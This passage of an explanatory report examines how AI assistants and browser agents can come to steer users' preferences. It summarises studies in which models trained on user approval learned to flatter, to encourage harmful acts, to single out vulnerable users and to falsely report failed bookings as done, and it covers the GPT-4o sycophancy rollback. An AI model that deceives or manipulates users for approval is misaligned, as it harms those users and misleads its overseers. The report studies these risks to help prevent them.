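| The total includes later costs | Influence like clickbait stops being worthwhile |

The same kind of influence can go through all three stages. In a numerical example in the paper's appendix, inaction earns 1 point per step. Influence loses 10 points in each of the first two steps, earns 9 in the third, and earns one point less in each later step. Influence is the better choice only at horizons of 6 to 15 steps. To choose a safe horizon, a developer would need to know how the rewards change over time for every kind of influence the agent might discover.

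Researchers first studied these incentives in recommender systems. Krueger and colleagues (2020) argued that under some training procedures, a system can learn the benefits of influence even when its stated objective covers only one step. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) called the resulting behaviour "user tampering" and showed in simulation that recommenders trained for engagement could develop it.

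### Training language models on users' approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether the same thing happens with language models. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. In each round, it talked to simulated users, who gave its replies a thumbs up or down. Training then made approved replies more likely and disapproved ones less likely, and the new version talked to more users.

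| Setting | What earned approval | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Talking through a personal problem | Support for a harmful habit | Encourage drug use, violence or theft |
| Booking a trip with a broken tool | No mention of the error | Say the booking had worked, or cast doubt on the trip |
| Deciding whether to try something harmful | A pleasant experience after trying it | Leave out the risks, so that more users tried it |
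| Political questions | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Training relied on chance variation in the model's replies and reinforced those that users approved, with no method for finding manipulative strategies.

The booking test is the closest to a browser agent's work, because the user couldn't see what happened when the model tried to book. If Ruth's agent falsely told her that it had bought her train ticket, she wouldn't discover the failure until she reached the station. If it instead asked whether she really wanted to travel in such bad weather, and she decided to stay at home, the failure would no longer matter to her, and the agent would have gained her approval by changing what she wanted.

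In the tests on personal problems, the researchers also reduced the share of users who would reward harmful replies to 2 percent. The model learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their background and gave almost everyone else appropriate advice. A stored profile could supply the same clues. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk on the experiments, Carroll (2024) describes one user's background information as part of the AI's memory.

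Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing in ordinary safety training did little in the tests on personal problems, even when it made up three quarters of the data. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but not reliably. In the booking test, this filtering stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to detect.

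These experiments show that such behaviour can emerge, but they don't measure how often it does in real products. Language models played all the users, and the researchers chose situations where they expected problems. They call one of these settings, about trying something harmful, unrealistic. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, showed the same pattern, but all of them date from 2024. Extending the horizon to ten steps didn't significantly increase harm compared with one or two. The researchers attribute this to unstable training, so the result isn't evidence for or against the theorem.

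### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added, among other changes, a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably amplified the problem because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

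OpenAI's standard evaluations before release looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to launch. It completed the release on 25 April and began rolling it back three days later, which took about a day.

In its first statement, reposted as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. This fits the clickbait example, in which a reply earns approval now but does harm that appears later.

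The case confirms that training on approval can change a widely used product in a direction its developers didn't intend. It is weaker evidence about preference drift, because OpenAI changed several things at once, called its explanation an early assessment, and did not report measuring whether users' opinions or wishes had changed. OpenAI saw stored memories make the sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that they did so generally.

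### What newer experiments add

Users' feedback can also change a model in ways unrelated to what the users wanted. Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, studied a training method that doesn't maximise approval. In each round, the model sees a request together with some feedback, and training teaches it to respond the same way without the feedback. The updated model then becomes the teacher for the next round.

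The experiment used 20 harmful requests that Qwen3 14B handled safely at first, and simulated users who praised its refusals. The model's compliance on a separate test of harmful requests rose from 31 percent to as much as 64 percent. Randomly chosen harmless requests didn't cause this loss of safety, but some specially selected ones did. The experiment measured changes in the model, not in its users. Still, it points to a risk in continually updating a browser agent's weights from its user's reactions, because even well-meant praise can weaken the agent's safeguards.

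Developers continue to train systems on simulated approval and engagement. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) describes a recommender that learns from a model of how users would respond. In tests over ten rounds of recommendations, it earned more simulated engagement than the systems it was compared with. The paper presents the user model as a useful but imperfect approximation of how people behave. A higher score in such a simulation can't show whether real users would be better off. *MIMESIS* (2026), which describes another simulator for training agents, makes this point about its own work and cites the experiments by Williams and colleagues.

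### Does this apply to an agent that only keeps notes?

An agent with fixed weights and a simple list of notes gets no direct incentive from Ruth to change her. It may record that she accepted brand A, but her acceptance doesn't trigger a training step that makes the agent more likely to repeat whatever persuaded her. Errors in its notes also aren't systematically biased towards whatever would make her easier to please.

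The agent may have learned such behaviour before Ruth began using it. If the developer trained the shared model on other people's approval, the model could already have a general tendency to flatter, or to treat trusting users differently. It would then use Ruth's profile to identify which kind of user she is. Williams and colleagues found that a model could make this distinction for users it had never seen, using only their descriptions.

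The software around a fixed model can also learn from approval. For example, the note-retrieval system VARS favours notes that led to a "thanks", so if a note such as "enjoys compliments" leads to more thanks, the software will keep choosing it. VARS assigns credit one reply at a time, so it can't trade a loss now for a larger gain later, but influence doesn't always require such a trade, as clickbait shows. An agent that writes its own notes could produce a similar effect by recording that Ruth accepts more suggestions when it praises her taste.

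A developer can bring back the longer horizon by comparing versions of the product. Suppose a company tests two memory designs on thousands of people like Ruth and keeps the one whose suggestions they accept more often. The first design varies the coffee, and the second repeats brand A. In a four-week test, the first scores higher, with 2.4 points to 1.6. In a twelve-week test, the second scores higher, with 8.8 to 7.2. The length of the test acts as the horizon, so a company that runs the longer test selects the design that changes its users, even though no model's weights have changed. OpenAI made a similar decision when it released the GPT-4o update partly because of positive results from users.

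Carroll and colleagues show that repeated selection can be as powerful as long-horizon training. In their example, a recommender predicts a long-term measure, such as how long someone will keep watching in a session, and always picks the item with the highest prediction. If its developer repeatedly deploys this seemingly one-step method, collects the results and retrains the predictor, the recommender will approach the same policy as reinforcement learning over the whole session, provided the predictions are accurate enough. The researchers caution that real predictions may not be that accurate, and that real products and users keep changing during this process.

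A company that compares only a few designs a year searches far less thoroughly than this and may never try one that strongly influences its users. Even so, an auditor can't rule out an incentive to influence users just by checking that the weights are fixed. The audit should also cover every measure the company uses to train the shared model, rank notes and choose between versions, and the period over which it collects each one. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI committed to blocking a release over testers' concerns even when user tests look good, so staff can reject a version that user approval alone would select.

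### Whether lost trust removes the incentive

One objection to this argument is that manipulating customers is bad business. If Ruth finds out that her agent has been steering her, she can delete her profile, stop using the agent for shopping or switch to a competitor. An agent that loses her in June earns nothing from her for the rest of the year, so training over a long enough horizon should teach it to be honest with her.

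*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes people who noticed sycophancy, stopped having conversations with the AI and used it only for practical tasks. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to support people's well-being, warns that pursuing short-term approval can undermine trust. A developer could therefore measure whether users still rely on the agent months later, as well as whether they accepted the shopping basket it filled today.

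The penalty works only if users notice. Ruth would soon discover that a train ticket didn't exist, but she might never learn that her agent discouraged a trip because it couldn't make the booking. Long-term use is also an imperfect measure of trust, since people can come back to something they no longer enjoy. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on research at the UK's AI Security Institute, Gausen (2025) reports that people in long-running studies sought more AI companionship while enjoying it less. A developer who measured only how often they returned would have counted the increase as success.

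Lost trust also doesn't protect users who come to approve of the change. Once changed, Bob gives +100 points every time he sees another conspiracy theory, so a longer horizon only increases the reward for influencing him. Similarly, once Ruth prefers brand A, she has no reason to complain about the agent that got her used to it.

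## Deciding which of a user's changing preferences to serve

Carroll and colleagues open their 2024 paper with Alice, who asks her AI assistant to guard against a change in her preferences, as Ruth never did with her taste in coffee. Alice has health problems, so she asks the assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard this and help her order fast food.

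Both requests are clear and both come from Alice, so filtering web pages or asking who the food is for won't help the assistant choose between them. In a worse version, training rewards the assistant for Alice's future satisfaction, and it learns that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up truly content with a diet that might have horrified her when she first asked for help.

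### Why full knowledge doesn't settle the question

Suppose the assistant knows everything relevant about Alice, so that any remaining difficulty doesn't come from a lack of information. It handles her Friday dinner for ten weeks and knows how "careful Alice", who made the first request, and "relaxed Alice", who made the second, would score each dinner.

| Dinner | Careful Alice | Relaxed Alice |
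|---|---|---|
| Healthy meal | 6 | 2 |
| Fast food | −4 | 9 |
| No help from the assistant | 1 | 1 |

Without the assistant's influence, Alice would be careful for the first six weeks and relaxed for the last four. If the assistant orders fast food and soothes her worries during the first six weeks, she becomes relaxed from the next dinner on and stays that way. Nothing else the assistant does affects her attitude.

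Careful Alice most prefers ten healthy meals, which she scores at 60, while relaxed Alice most prefers ten fast-food dinners, which she scores at 90. Carroll and colleagues call a case "normatively ambiguous" when no single policy is best for every possible version of the user, as is true here. The assistant already knows all the facts about Alice, so someone has to decide which Alice's scores count.

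### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide which of a user's changing preferences to serve. A developer could use any of them as a training objective. The table applies each one to Alice's dinners.

| Objective | Who judges the dinners | What the assistant does | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Alice as she is at each dinner | Soothes her in week 1 and orders fast food every week | It gains by changing her |
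| Final | Alice as she is at the end | Orders fast food every week | It ignores everyone she was before |
| Initial | Alice as she was at the start | Orders healthy meals every week | It holds her to an old view, even if she had good reason to change |
| Natural-shift | Alice as she would have been that week without the assistant | Orders healthy meals for six weeks, then fast food | It can't help her do better than she would have done alone |
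| Constrained real-time | Alice at each dinner, but the assistant may not alter how her attitude develops | The same | Most useful help affects people a little, so it may permit almost nothing |
| Myopic | Alice at each dinner, one dinner at a time | The same | It still favours influence that pays immediately, such as clickbait |
| Privileged | The version of Alice that the designer considers right | Orders whatever that version wants | The designer has to pick one |
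| Pareto-efficient | Every version of Alice, each judging all ten dinners | Orders fast food at most five times and healthy meals otherwise | It doesn't choose among these plans, and in other cases only inaction passes |

Under the real-time objective, changing Alice scores 77 (−4 for the first dinner and 9 for each of the other nine), while waiting for her to relax by herself scores 72 (six dinners at 6 and four at 9). But this comparison treats a 9 from relaxed Alice as worth more than a 6 from careful Alice, when she may just score more generously in that mood. Both versions could also exaggerate. Careful Alice could protect herself by scoring fast food at −100, and relaxed Alice could then cancel that out by scoring it at 100.

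The final objective resembles a common way of training chatbots. People rate a reply after reading it, when any flattery or false confidence has already affected them. Training an assistant on Alice's ratings at the end of the ten weeks would give it no incentive to follow her original request.

The Pareto-efficient objective does not require comparing scores between versions of the user. It first excludes any plan that some version likes less than inaction. A remaining plan qualifies only if no other plan would please one version more without pleasing another less. Careful Alice scores ten dinners without help at 10. With help, her score is 60 minus 10 for each fast-food dinner, so she likes plans with up to five fast-food dinners at least as much as no help. Relaxed Alice prefers all these plans to no help, so they pass the first test.

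Suppose instead that both versions scored a dinner without help at 5. Careful Alice would then need at least nine healthy meals for each fast-food dinner, while relaxed Alice would accept at most one. No plan satisfies both, so the assistant would have to do nothing. Carroll and colleagues find the same result for Bob, whom the system could turn into a conspiracy theorist, and for Diana, who welcomes nudges to exercise only after she has started.

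The objective is more useful when a person's possible selves agree on something. In another example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Each future self would favour its own career, but every version of Taylor thinks that staying undecided is worst. The assistant may therefore encourage either choice.

### Parfit's reluctant poet

An assistant that serves only the user's initial preference can still have a reason to change the user, even though it gets no reward for satisfying later preferences. Carroll and colleagues show this with a case adapted from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy, but he isn't pursuing it. His assistant could serve that initial preference by motivating him to become a poet, but he would hate the life once he was living it.

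An assistant that serves Derek's initial preference pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, because his initial, ambitious self would score that life highly. Living that life changes his preferences, even though the assistant has no incentive to change them, and he then scores every step at −10.

The natural-shift objective fails in the same way. Without the assistant, Derek would never become a poet and so would stay ambitious, so this objective evaluates every step by his ambitious preferences. The myopic objective also leads the assistant to push him into poetry. Under the real-time, constrained and Pareto-efficient objectives, the assistant does not push him.

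Similarly, an assistant that served only Alice's first request would have a reason to make her anxious about every meal if that were the surest way to keep her eating salads.

### Penalising unnatural change

One remedy is to let a system influence its users but penalise it for changing their preferences in ways they would not have changed anyway. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) train a model on users' past choices to predict how their preferences would develop under a new recommender. They also predict how the same preferences would develop if recommendations were random, and call this the natural shift. The recommender then learns to maximise the sum of three scores, which rate the items users choose by their preferences at the time, their initial preferences and their naturally shifted preferences.

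The table gives the results for simulated users, with reinforcement learning over ten steps.

| Whose preferences score the chosen items | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Users' preferences at the time | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Users' initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Users' naturally shifted preferences | −1.09 | 4.57 |

With the penalty, the recommender scored about 30 percent lower on the measure a company would normally use, but it chose items that users would also have liked if it had not changed their preferences. The benefit remained when the recommender trained on the learned model of users instead of the simulated users themselves. However, the researchers had designed the simulation to give an unpenalised system an incentive to manipulate users.

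The method needs a rule linking preferences to choices and enough histories to learn how preferences change. The researchers trained their model on 7,500 simulated histories, whereas Alice's assistant has only hers. Its developer could train the model on other customers' histories, but would then have to assume that Alice's preferences change as theirs do. Random recommendations also poorly approximate her life without an assistant, because people don't choose dinner at random.

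### Ignoring the path through the user's preferences

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, try to remove the agent's incentive to influence the user. They call part of the world, such as a person's political beliefs, "delicate" if what we want for it is hard to specify and deliberately manipulating it can easily do harm. They then train the agent only on those effects of its actions that don't pass through the delicate part.

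To do this, the developer calculates the reward as if the delicate part had followed its default course:

score of an action = reward if the agent takes the action, but the user's preferences develop as they would have under a default action

For Alice, the default could be that the assistant never soothes her worries. If it soothes her in week 1 and orders fast food throughout, the first six dinners are still scored by her careful preferences. This plan scores 6 × (−4) + 4 × 9 = 12, while waiting scores 72, so the assistant gains nothing by changing her early.

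An agent trained this way can still respond to changes it didn't try to cause. In a small test, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts, but someone is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects 10 points. The path-specific agent takes the long way round for 1 point, but it takes the short path if the person ends up in the river by accident. Likewise, Alice's assistant could order fast food if she had changed her mind for her own reasons.

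Removing an agent's incentive to change a user's preferences doesn't stop it from changing them. Farquhar and colleagues also tested a simulated recommender whose users grew more interested in whatever it showed them. The path-specific objective slowed this drift without meaningfully reducing accuracy, but didn't stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift. The method is therefore safe only if the user's preferences are "stable", meaning that accidental influence is unlikely to do harm.

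The developer also needs a causal map of how the agent's actions affect the user, and a way to observe at least part of the user's state of mind. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments can't identify these path-specific effects beyond a single time step, so the developer has to rely on a simulation or further assumptions, however many trials they run on Alice.

### Asking users how they want to change

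Some people want their preferences to change. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) give the example that one of them dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them. A system that penalised every unnatural change would be slow to help him. They argue that a causal analysis can't separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones, so the system has to learn the user's meta-preferences (preferences about preferences).

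Alice's two requests look less contradictory in these terms. A person who enjoys fast food and wishes she didn't has what Ashton and Franklin call a guilty pleasure. They suggest that a nearby fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants to eat now without changing their wish to be healthy. But someone with a guilty pleasure doesn't necessarily want to lose it. Alice might want to always enjoy burgers but eat them only on her birthday.

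People also care about how their preferences change. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) calls these concerns "preference-change preferences" and distinguishes permissible change from manipulation. Alice might be glad to lose her taste for burgers through cooking lessons but object if her assistant scared her off them.

Ashton and Franklin propose asking for consent before showing something that would change the user, much as film ratings warn viewers about a film's content. The system could also tell users what it has inferred and let them reject it. If someone's history suggested a taste for 1970s musicals and the user said this was wrong, the system would treat the pattern as an anomaly. They admit that a system could still get around these safeguards by changing the user's meta-preferences first.

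| Remedy | What it needs to know | Could an agent with one user know it? |
|---|---|---|
| Penalise unnatural change | How the user would change with the agent and without it | Only by assuming that the user resembles other people |
| Ignore the path through preferences | How each action affects the user's mind, and the default course | Only from a simulation or assumptions, since experiments on the user aren't enough |
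| Ask about change | What effect an action would have, and whether the user wants it | It can ask what the user wants, but can rarely predict the effect |

Asking is the most practical of these for a browser agent, because Alice can supply the missing information herself. The agent can ask whether she wants help resisting burgers without predicting how one burger will affect her attitude to health.

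### Cravings and changes of mind

Whether the agent should follow Alice's first request depends partly on what kind of change she has gone through. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2021) compares two kinds. In his example of temptation, he wants to spend five minutes on social media at lunchtime. He knows that once he logs on he will want to stay for thirty, and that after logging off he will again wish he had stayed for five. The change is brief and reverses itself, so most of us favor the earlier preference.

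His other example is adopting a child. Before adopting, he prefers to spend his time seeing friends and volunteering at an evening club, but he expects to prefer looking after the child if he adopts. That change would last, and it's much less obvious that his earlier preference should take priority. Alice resembles the person on social media if she wants a burger at nine in the evening and regrets it by breakfast, but if she has lived with her illness for a year and decided she would rather enjoy her food, she is closer to the parent.

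Alice's meta-preferences may not settle the second case because, as Pettigrew points out, meta-preferences often change along with the preferences they are about. Before adopting a child, he prefers being someone who puts his friends first, but afterwards he would prefer being someone who puts his child first. Relaxed Alice may likewise be glad that she has stopped worrying, so asking her which attitude she prefers to have would give different answers before and after the change.

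Pettigrew's own solution is to treat a person as a group of past, present and future selves. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, a book he wrote after a long period of deciding whether to adopt, he describes himself as a "corporate entity" made up of selves with different values. Each self makes decisions using a weighted average of what all of them want. With the scores above, and w as careful Alice's share of the weight, the two kinds of dinner come out as:

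healthy meal = 6w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + 4w

fast food = −4w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 13w

Healthy meals get the higher weighted average if careful Alice has more than about 41 percent of the weight. Averaging produces a decision when the selves disagree, but someone still has to choose the weights, and the scores have to be on the same scale. Carroll and colleagues add that choosing new weights at every decision could produce inconsistent plans.

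Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, argues that how you feel about a life while you are leading it matters most. He considers someone who will prefer being unmarried if they marry, and being married if they don't. His view helps explain why pushing Derek into poetry seems wrong. It is a risky rule for an AI assistant, though, because a system that can shape its user's feelings can make almost any life feel acceptable to the person living it.

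Elster described a related problem in *Sour Grapes*, first published in 1983. A fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. He stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them, so his not wanting them doesn't show that he loses nothing by going without. Elster calls preferences formed this way adaptive preferences. If Alice's assistant refused to order her fast food for a year and she then said she had never much liked it, that would be weak evidence that refusing had been right.

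Public policy has a similar difficulty with nudges, which steer people towards a choice without forcing them. A common test is whether the people nudged judge themselves better off. In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2022) examines cases where people approve of a nudge only because it changed their values. According to Carroll and colleagues, he proposes that people should approve both before and after the nudge. Carroll and colleagues' Pareto-efficient objective extends this test to long sequences of actions and is just as cautious.

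### Should Alice's latest word govern?

The case for ordering the burger is strong. Alice is an adult, she is the one who will eat it, and she may have learned something since March, such as a good result from her doctor. An assistant that overrules her because of an old note is assuming it knows her better than she knows herself. The errors described in earlier sections also make such notes unreliable, while the assistant can read her current request directly.

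Parfit gives a philosophical argument for the same view. According to Luper's *Past Desires and the Dead*, Parfit holds that we have no reason to fulfil desires we no longer care about. If Alice no longer cares about her old resolution, the assistant would serve nobody by enforcing it. Luper has doubts about Parfit's argument, and the argument wouldn't apply anyway if Alice still cares about her health when she asks for the burger.

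The reply is that Alice foresaw she would ask for fast food, and her first request told the assistant what to do when she did. Pettigrew calls this the binding approach, and his example is an app that logs him out of social media after five minutes. If an assistant always obeys the latest request, Alice can't use it this way. That also limits her autonomy, because she loses a way of carrying out her own plans.

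Binding people to their earlier preferences can go too far. Pettigrew objects to a theory that requires people to stick to whatever plan they once thought best, because it would give the "dead hand of the past" too much control. *How should we treat our future selves?* defends an obligation to preserve one's future agency and a "right to an open present". On that view, Alice could reasonably ask the agent to help her through an evening's craving, but a refusal she could never lift would be much harder to justify.

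The age of a binding request may matter too. Parfit (1973) calls two stages of a life "connected" when they share direct psychological links, such as a memory of an experience or an intention later carried out. Alice probably has many such links to the person she was last Tuesday and fewer to the person she was ten years ago. That is a reason for a binding request to expire, even if nobody has withdrawn it.

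### Are preferences the right target?

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), by Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, rejects the question of which preference to serve as a starting point. They argue that preferences represent human values poorly, and that the usual theory of rational choice gives no basis for judging which preferences are acceptable. They propose that AI systems instead follow standards suited to their social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that everyone affected should help negotiate those standards.

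*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) adds that a preference only ranks options and leaves out why the person holds it. Researchers have tried to correct preferences by removing biases or discounting choices made under addiction, but deciding what to remove already requires a view of what is good for people. A profile that records only "salad over burgers" omits the reason, which is that Alice was ill. If the profile included the reason, the assistant could ask whether it still applies.

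A role standard would help in the darker version of Alice's story, because a good assistant doesn't talk people out of medical worries to make them easier to please, even if they are satisfied afterwards. It helps less with the burger, since a dietitian might urge her to wait while a waiter would bring it. Whoever writes the standard for browser agents must still decide how firmly an assistant should hold people to their own promises.

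### Rules for Alice's assistant

A designer can't satisfy both versions of Alice, but can choose in advance how the assistant handles a request that contradicts an earlier one.

| Rule | When Alice asks for fast food | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Obey the latest request | The assistant orders it | Alice's ability to bind herself |
| Remind, then obey | It mentions her earlier request and the reason, then orders if she confirms | Protection from a strong craving, since confirming takes a second |
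| Wait overnight | It declines, and lifts the ban if she asks again the next morning | One dinner, if she really has changed her mind |
| Refuse until a date she chose | It declines until the date, then asks whether to renew | Her freedom to use the assistant as she likes until then |
| Act only where all versions agree | It helps with meals that both versions prefer to no help | Most help with the choice they disagree about |

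A sensible default is for the agent to remind the user of her earlier preference and then do what she now asks. This respects her current decision and gives her information she may have forgotten. Most remembered preferences, such as a favourite brand, don't need a reminder.

Alice asked for more than the default, and the assistant can best find out how much more when she first makes the request. It could ask, "If you change your mind, should I remind you, make you wait until morning, or refuse until a date you choose?" It could also ask about exceptions, such as birthdays. Alice then decides how strictly to bind herself while she is being careful, and she always has a way out, agreed to in advance, when she is more relaxed.

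The overnight wait works best if cravings are common and real changes of mind are rare. Suppose Alice has a craving on twenty evenings a year and changes her mind for good once. If every craving fades by morning, the wait prevents twenty orders she would regret and one she would stand by. She could fairly complain about losing that one if she had changed her mind because her doctor gave her the all-clear that afternoon.

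Whichever option Alice picks, the assistant shouldn't try to persuade her to drop the limit, and its developer shouldn't count her satisfaction after she drops it as a success in training. These two rules also prevent some honest persuasion that she might have welcomed. Only a message from Alice herself should be able to lift the limit, because otherwise a restaurant could lift it by writing on its page that she had changed her mind.

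Alice can still open the restaurant's site and order for herself, so an assistant's refusal binds her less than Pettigrew's app does. A designer could try to strengthen the refusal by blocking the site, but that would give the assistant control over choices Alice never delegated to it.

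## Testing whether an agent follows its user or steers them

A year after Ruth starts shopping with a browser agent, she accepts nine in ten of its suggestions, up from six in ten. The agent may have learned her tastes, or her tastes may have shifted toward what it buys. Her acceptance rate would rise either way, so a test needs several separate measures.

### Five measurements

| Measurement | What to calculate | Example |
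|---|---|---|
| Delay | Time from a real change to the first action that follows it | Ruth starts eating meat on 1 March, and the agent first orders her some on 20 March |
| False updates | Share of profile changes that match no change in the user | "Likes meat", after her brother's visit |
| Planted updates accepted | Share of planted claims that enter the profile, and share that affect an action | "Likes meat", from a hidden line on a recipe page |
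| Scope errors | Share of tasks outside a note's scope in which the agent follows the note | Permission to swap tomatoes, used to buy a train ticket |
| Influence | Difference between what the user wants and what she would have wanted without the agent | Ruth prefers brand A because the agent kept buying it |

Averaging the measurements could give the same middling score to an agent that never changes its profile and one that accepts every claim. The first makes no false updates and accepts no planted claims but misses every real change, while the second follows real changes at once but also accepts every planted claim.

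Measuring influence requires comparing the user with how she would have been without the agent. Delay, false updates, planted updates and scope errors are measured by comparing the agent with its user, so these measures can miss influence. If the agent gets Ruth used to brand A and records her new taste the same day, the delay is zero and the update is true. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) argues for this reason that developers should ask how a system affects a person's preferences over time, as well as whether it satisfies them.

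A user's satisfaction score can rise while the agent's influence over them grows. In the invented figures below, Ruth's acceptance rate rises by the same amount with both agents, but only one of them changes what she buys when she shops alone.

| | Week 1 | Week 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that learns when she wants which coffee: suggestions accepted | 60% | 90% |
| Brand A among her purchases when she shops alone | 50% | 50% |
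| Agent that gets her used to brand A: suggestions accepted | 60% | 90% |
| Brand A among her purchases when she shops alone | 50% | 90% |

In a 2022 simulation by Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, the recommender that best suited users' current preferences served their original preferences poorly.

Satisfaction ratings also can't reflect a loss the user never sees, such as the missing warnings in Cahyono's tests. Most of those omissions went unmentioned even when the user had stated the preference herself, so she would have had no reason to rate the answers lower.

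### What current benchmarks measure

Five benchmarks from 2026 test how well agents use what they know about a person. Two were discussed earlier: *Persona2Web*, by Kim and colleagues, and *VitaBench 2.0*, which covers deliveries, local services and travel. *PersonaTrail* (Yang, Ki and colleagues, 2026) builds its user histories from recordings of software agents browsing live websites in character. *AdaptArena* (Shin, Lù and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach with a shop, a discussion forum and a map service. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) contains six months of generated conversation for each simulated user, and models must choose which of five replies would suit that user now.

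| Benchmark | Size | Best score in the main test | Changes in what the user wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona2Web | 50 users, 105 websites | 13% of tasks | None |
| PersonaTrail | 2,524 requests, 317 websites | 62.7% of preference tasks on one site, 26.4% across several | None |
| AdaptArena | 480 tasks, 10 users | 15.6% of tasks | None |
| VitaBench 2.0 | 56 users, over 2,000 preferences | 0.503 out of 1, averaged over four attempts | Written in advance |
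| HorizonBench | 4,245 questions, 360 users | 52.8% of questions | Written in advance |

An agent can score low because it misjudged the user or because it made mistakes in using the website. When Shin and colleagues told the agent the relevant preference, its best success rate rose from 15.6 to 82.9 percent, so most failures came from working out the preference. Two people who looked at the raw histories identified the right preference 86 percent of the time, so the histories usually contained enough evidence. In Persona2Web, by contrast, an explicit profile raised the best score only from 13 to 27 percent. In VitaBench 2.0, the best model family scored only about 53 percent even when given the correct preferences. An auditor should therefore run each task twice, once with the correct preference supplied and once without, to separate errors about the user from errors in using the website.

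Memory can also lose information that the model would have used. On VitaBench 2.0, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.503 with the full history and 0.454 when it relied on its own notes. Consistency also matters, because a user usually gets only one attempt at a task. Even with the full history, the model succeeded in all four attempts on only about a third of tasks.

HorizonBench comes closest to measuring whether an agent follows a real change in its user's preferences. In one example, a user who likes Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and now wants direct advice. She mentions the new job but never says that her preference has changed. One of the wrong answer options always fits the old preference, so the benchmark can measure how often a model chooses it.

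All 25 models in the main test chose the outdated answer slightly more often than chance would predict. It made up 29 percent of wrong answers, compared with the 25 percent expected if errors were evenly spread. Accuracy was only 2.7 percentage points lower for changed preferences than for unchanged ones. Most errors therefore had some other cause, such as the length of the history, which averaged about 4,300 messages. The researchers also made the test hard by keeping only questions that five models had answered wrongly without the history.

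Newer models still make many mistakes when a user's preferences change. On 200 questions about changed preferences, Gemini 4 Argon scored 63.5 percent and GPT-6 Astra 28.5 percent. Giving them only the relevant conversations didn't help, but adding one sentence to those conversations that stated the change raised their scores by 11 and 22 points. Searching for text similar to the question didn't help other models either. It found the conversation about the life event behind the change 18.5 percent of the time, slightly less often than a random draw would have. A builder who wants an agent to adapt quickly therefore can't rely on better search. The agent has to infer that a new job may change how the user wants it to answer, or ask.

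### Why a script hides influence

None of these five benchmarks can detect whether an agent influences its user's preferences. In Persona2Web, PersonaTrail and AdaptArena, those preferences never change. In VitaBench 2.0, researchers scripted by hand every addition, deletion and change to the user's preferences between tasks. HorizonBench sets the preference changes before generating conversations from them, and the model under test only answers questions about the finished record.

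Influence measured against the inaction baseline is zero by construction, because the scripted user, Ruth, follows the same path whatever the agent does. A manipulative agent would therefore get the same result as a careful one. If it spent weeks praising brand A, Ruth would still want what the script specified, and the praise would count as wasted effort. PAHF's four-phase test and the D-PREFGUARD benchmark have the same limit, because their preference changes are also scripted in advance.

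Yang and colleagues point out that their software could simulate drift by switching a preference halfway through a history. That would measure the agent's delay in adapting, but not its influence on the user. Shin and colleagues describe the ideal test as one in which the agent gets to know a user over a long period, but reject it because it would be expensive, hard to scale and hard to reproduce. Those are good reasons to use recorded histories when the aim is to rank models, but a developer can't cite the resulting scores as evidence that an agent doesn't steer people.

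### A simulated user who can change

A simulation can measure an agent's influence only if the simulated user's preferences respond to what the agent does. *AcCoRD* (2026) partly meets this requirement with simulated shoppers and travellers who respond to the agent's questions. They reveal some preferences only if the agent asks directly, and mention a second choice only after hearing that the first is unavailable. The agent's behaviour affects what these users disclose, but fixed rules still determine what they want.

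A minimal model of a user who can change needs one more rule. Let p be the chance that Ruth would pick brand A if she shopped alone. Each week she drinks one of two brands, and her taste moves slightly towards it:

new p = p + k × (a − p)

Here a is 1 if she drank brand A and 0 if she drank brand B, and k sets how easily her taste changes. With k = 0.05, drinking brand A for a week moves her taste 5 percent of the way from where it is now to always choosing A.

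The tester then runs the same simulated Ruth three times, with the same starting taste and the same outside events:

1. With no agent, she picks her own coffee.
2. With a frozen profile, an agent buys the coffee but never updates its notes. Its profile slightly overstates her taste, at 70 percent brand A, and it buys in that proportion.
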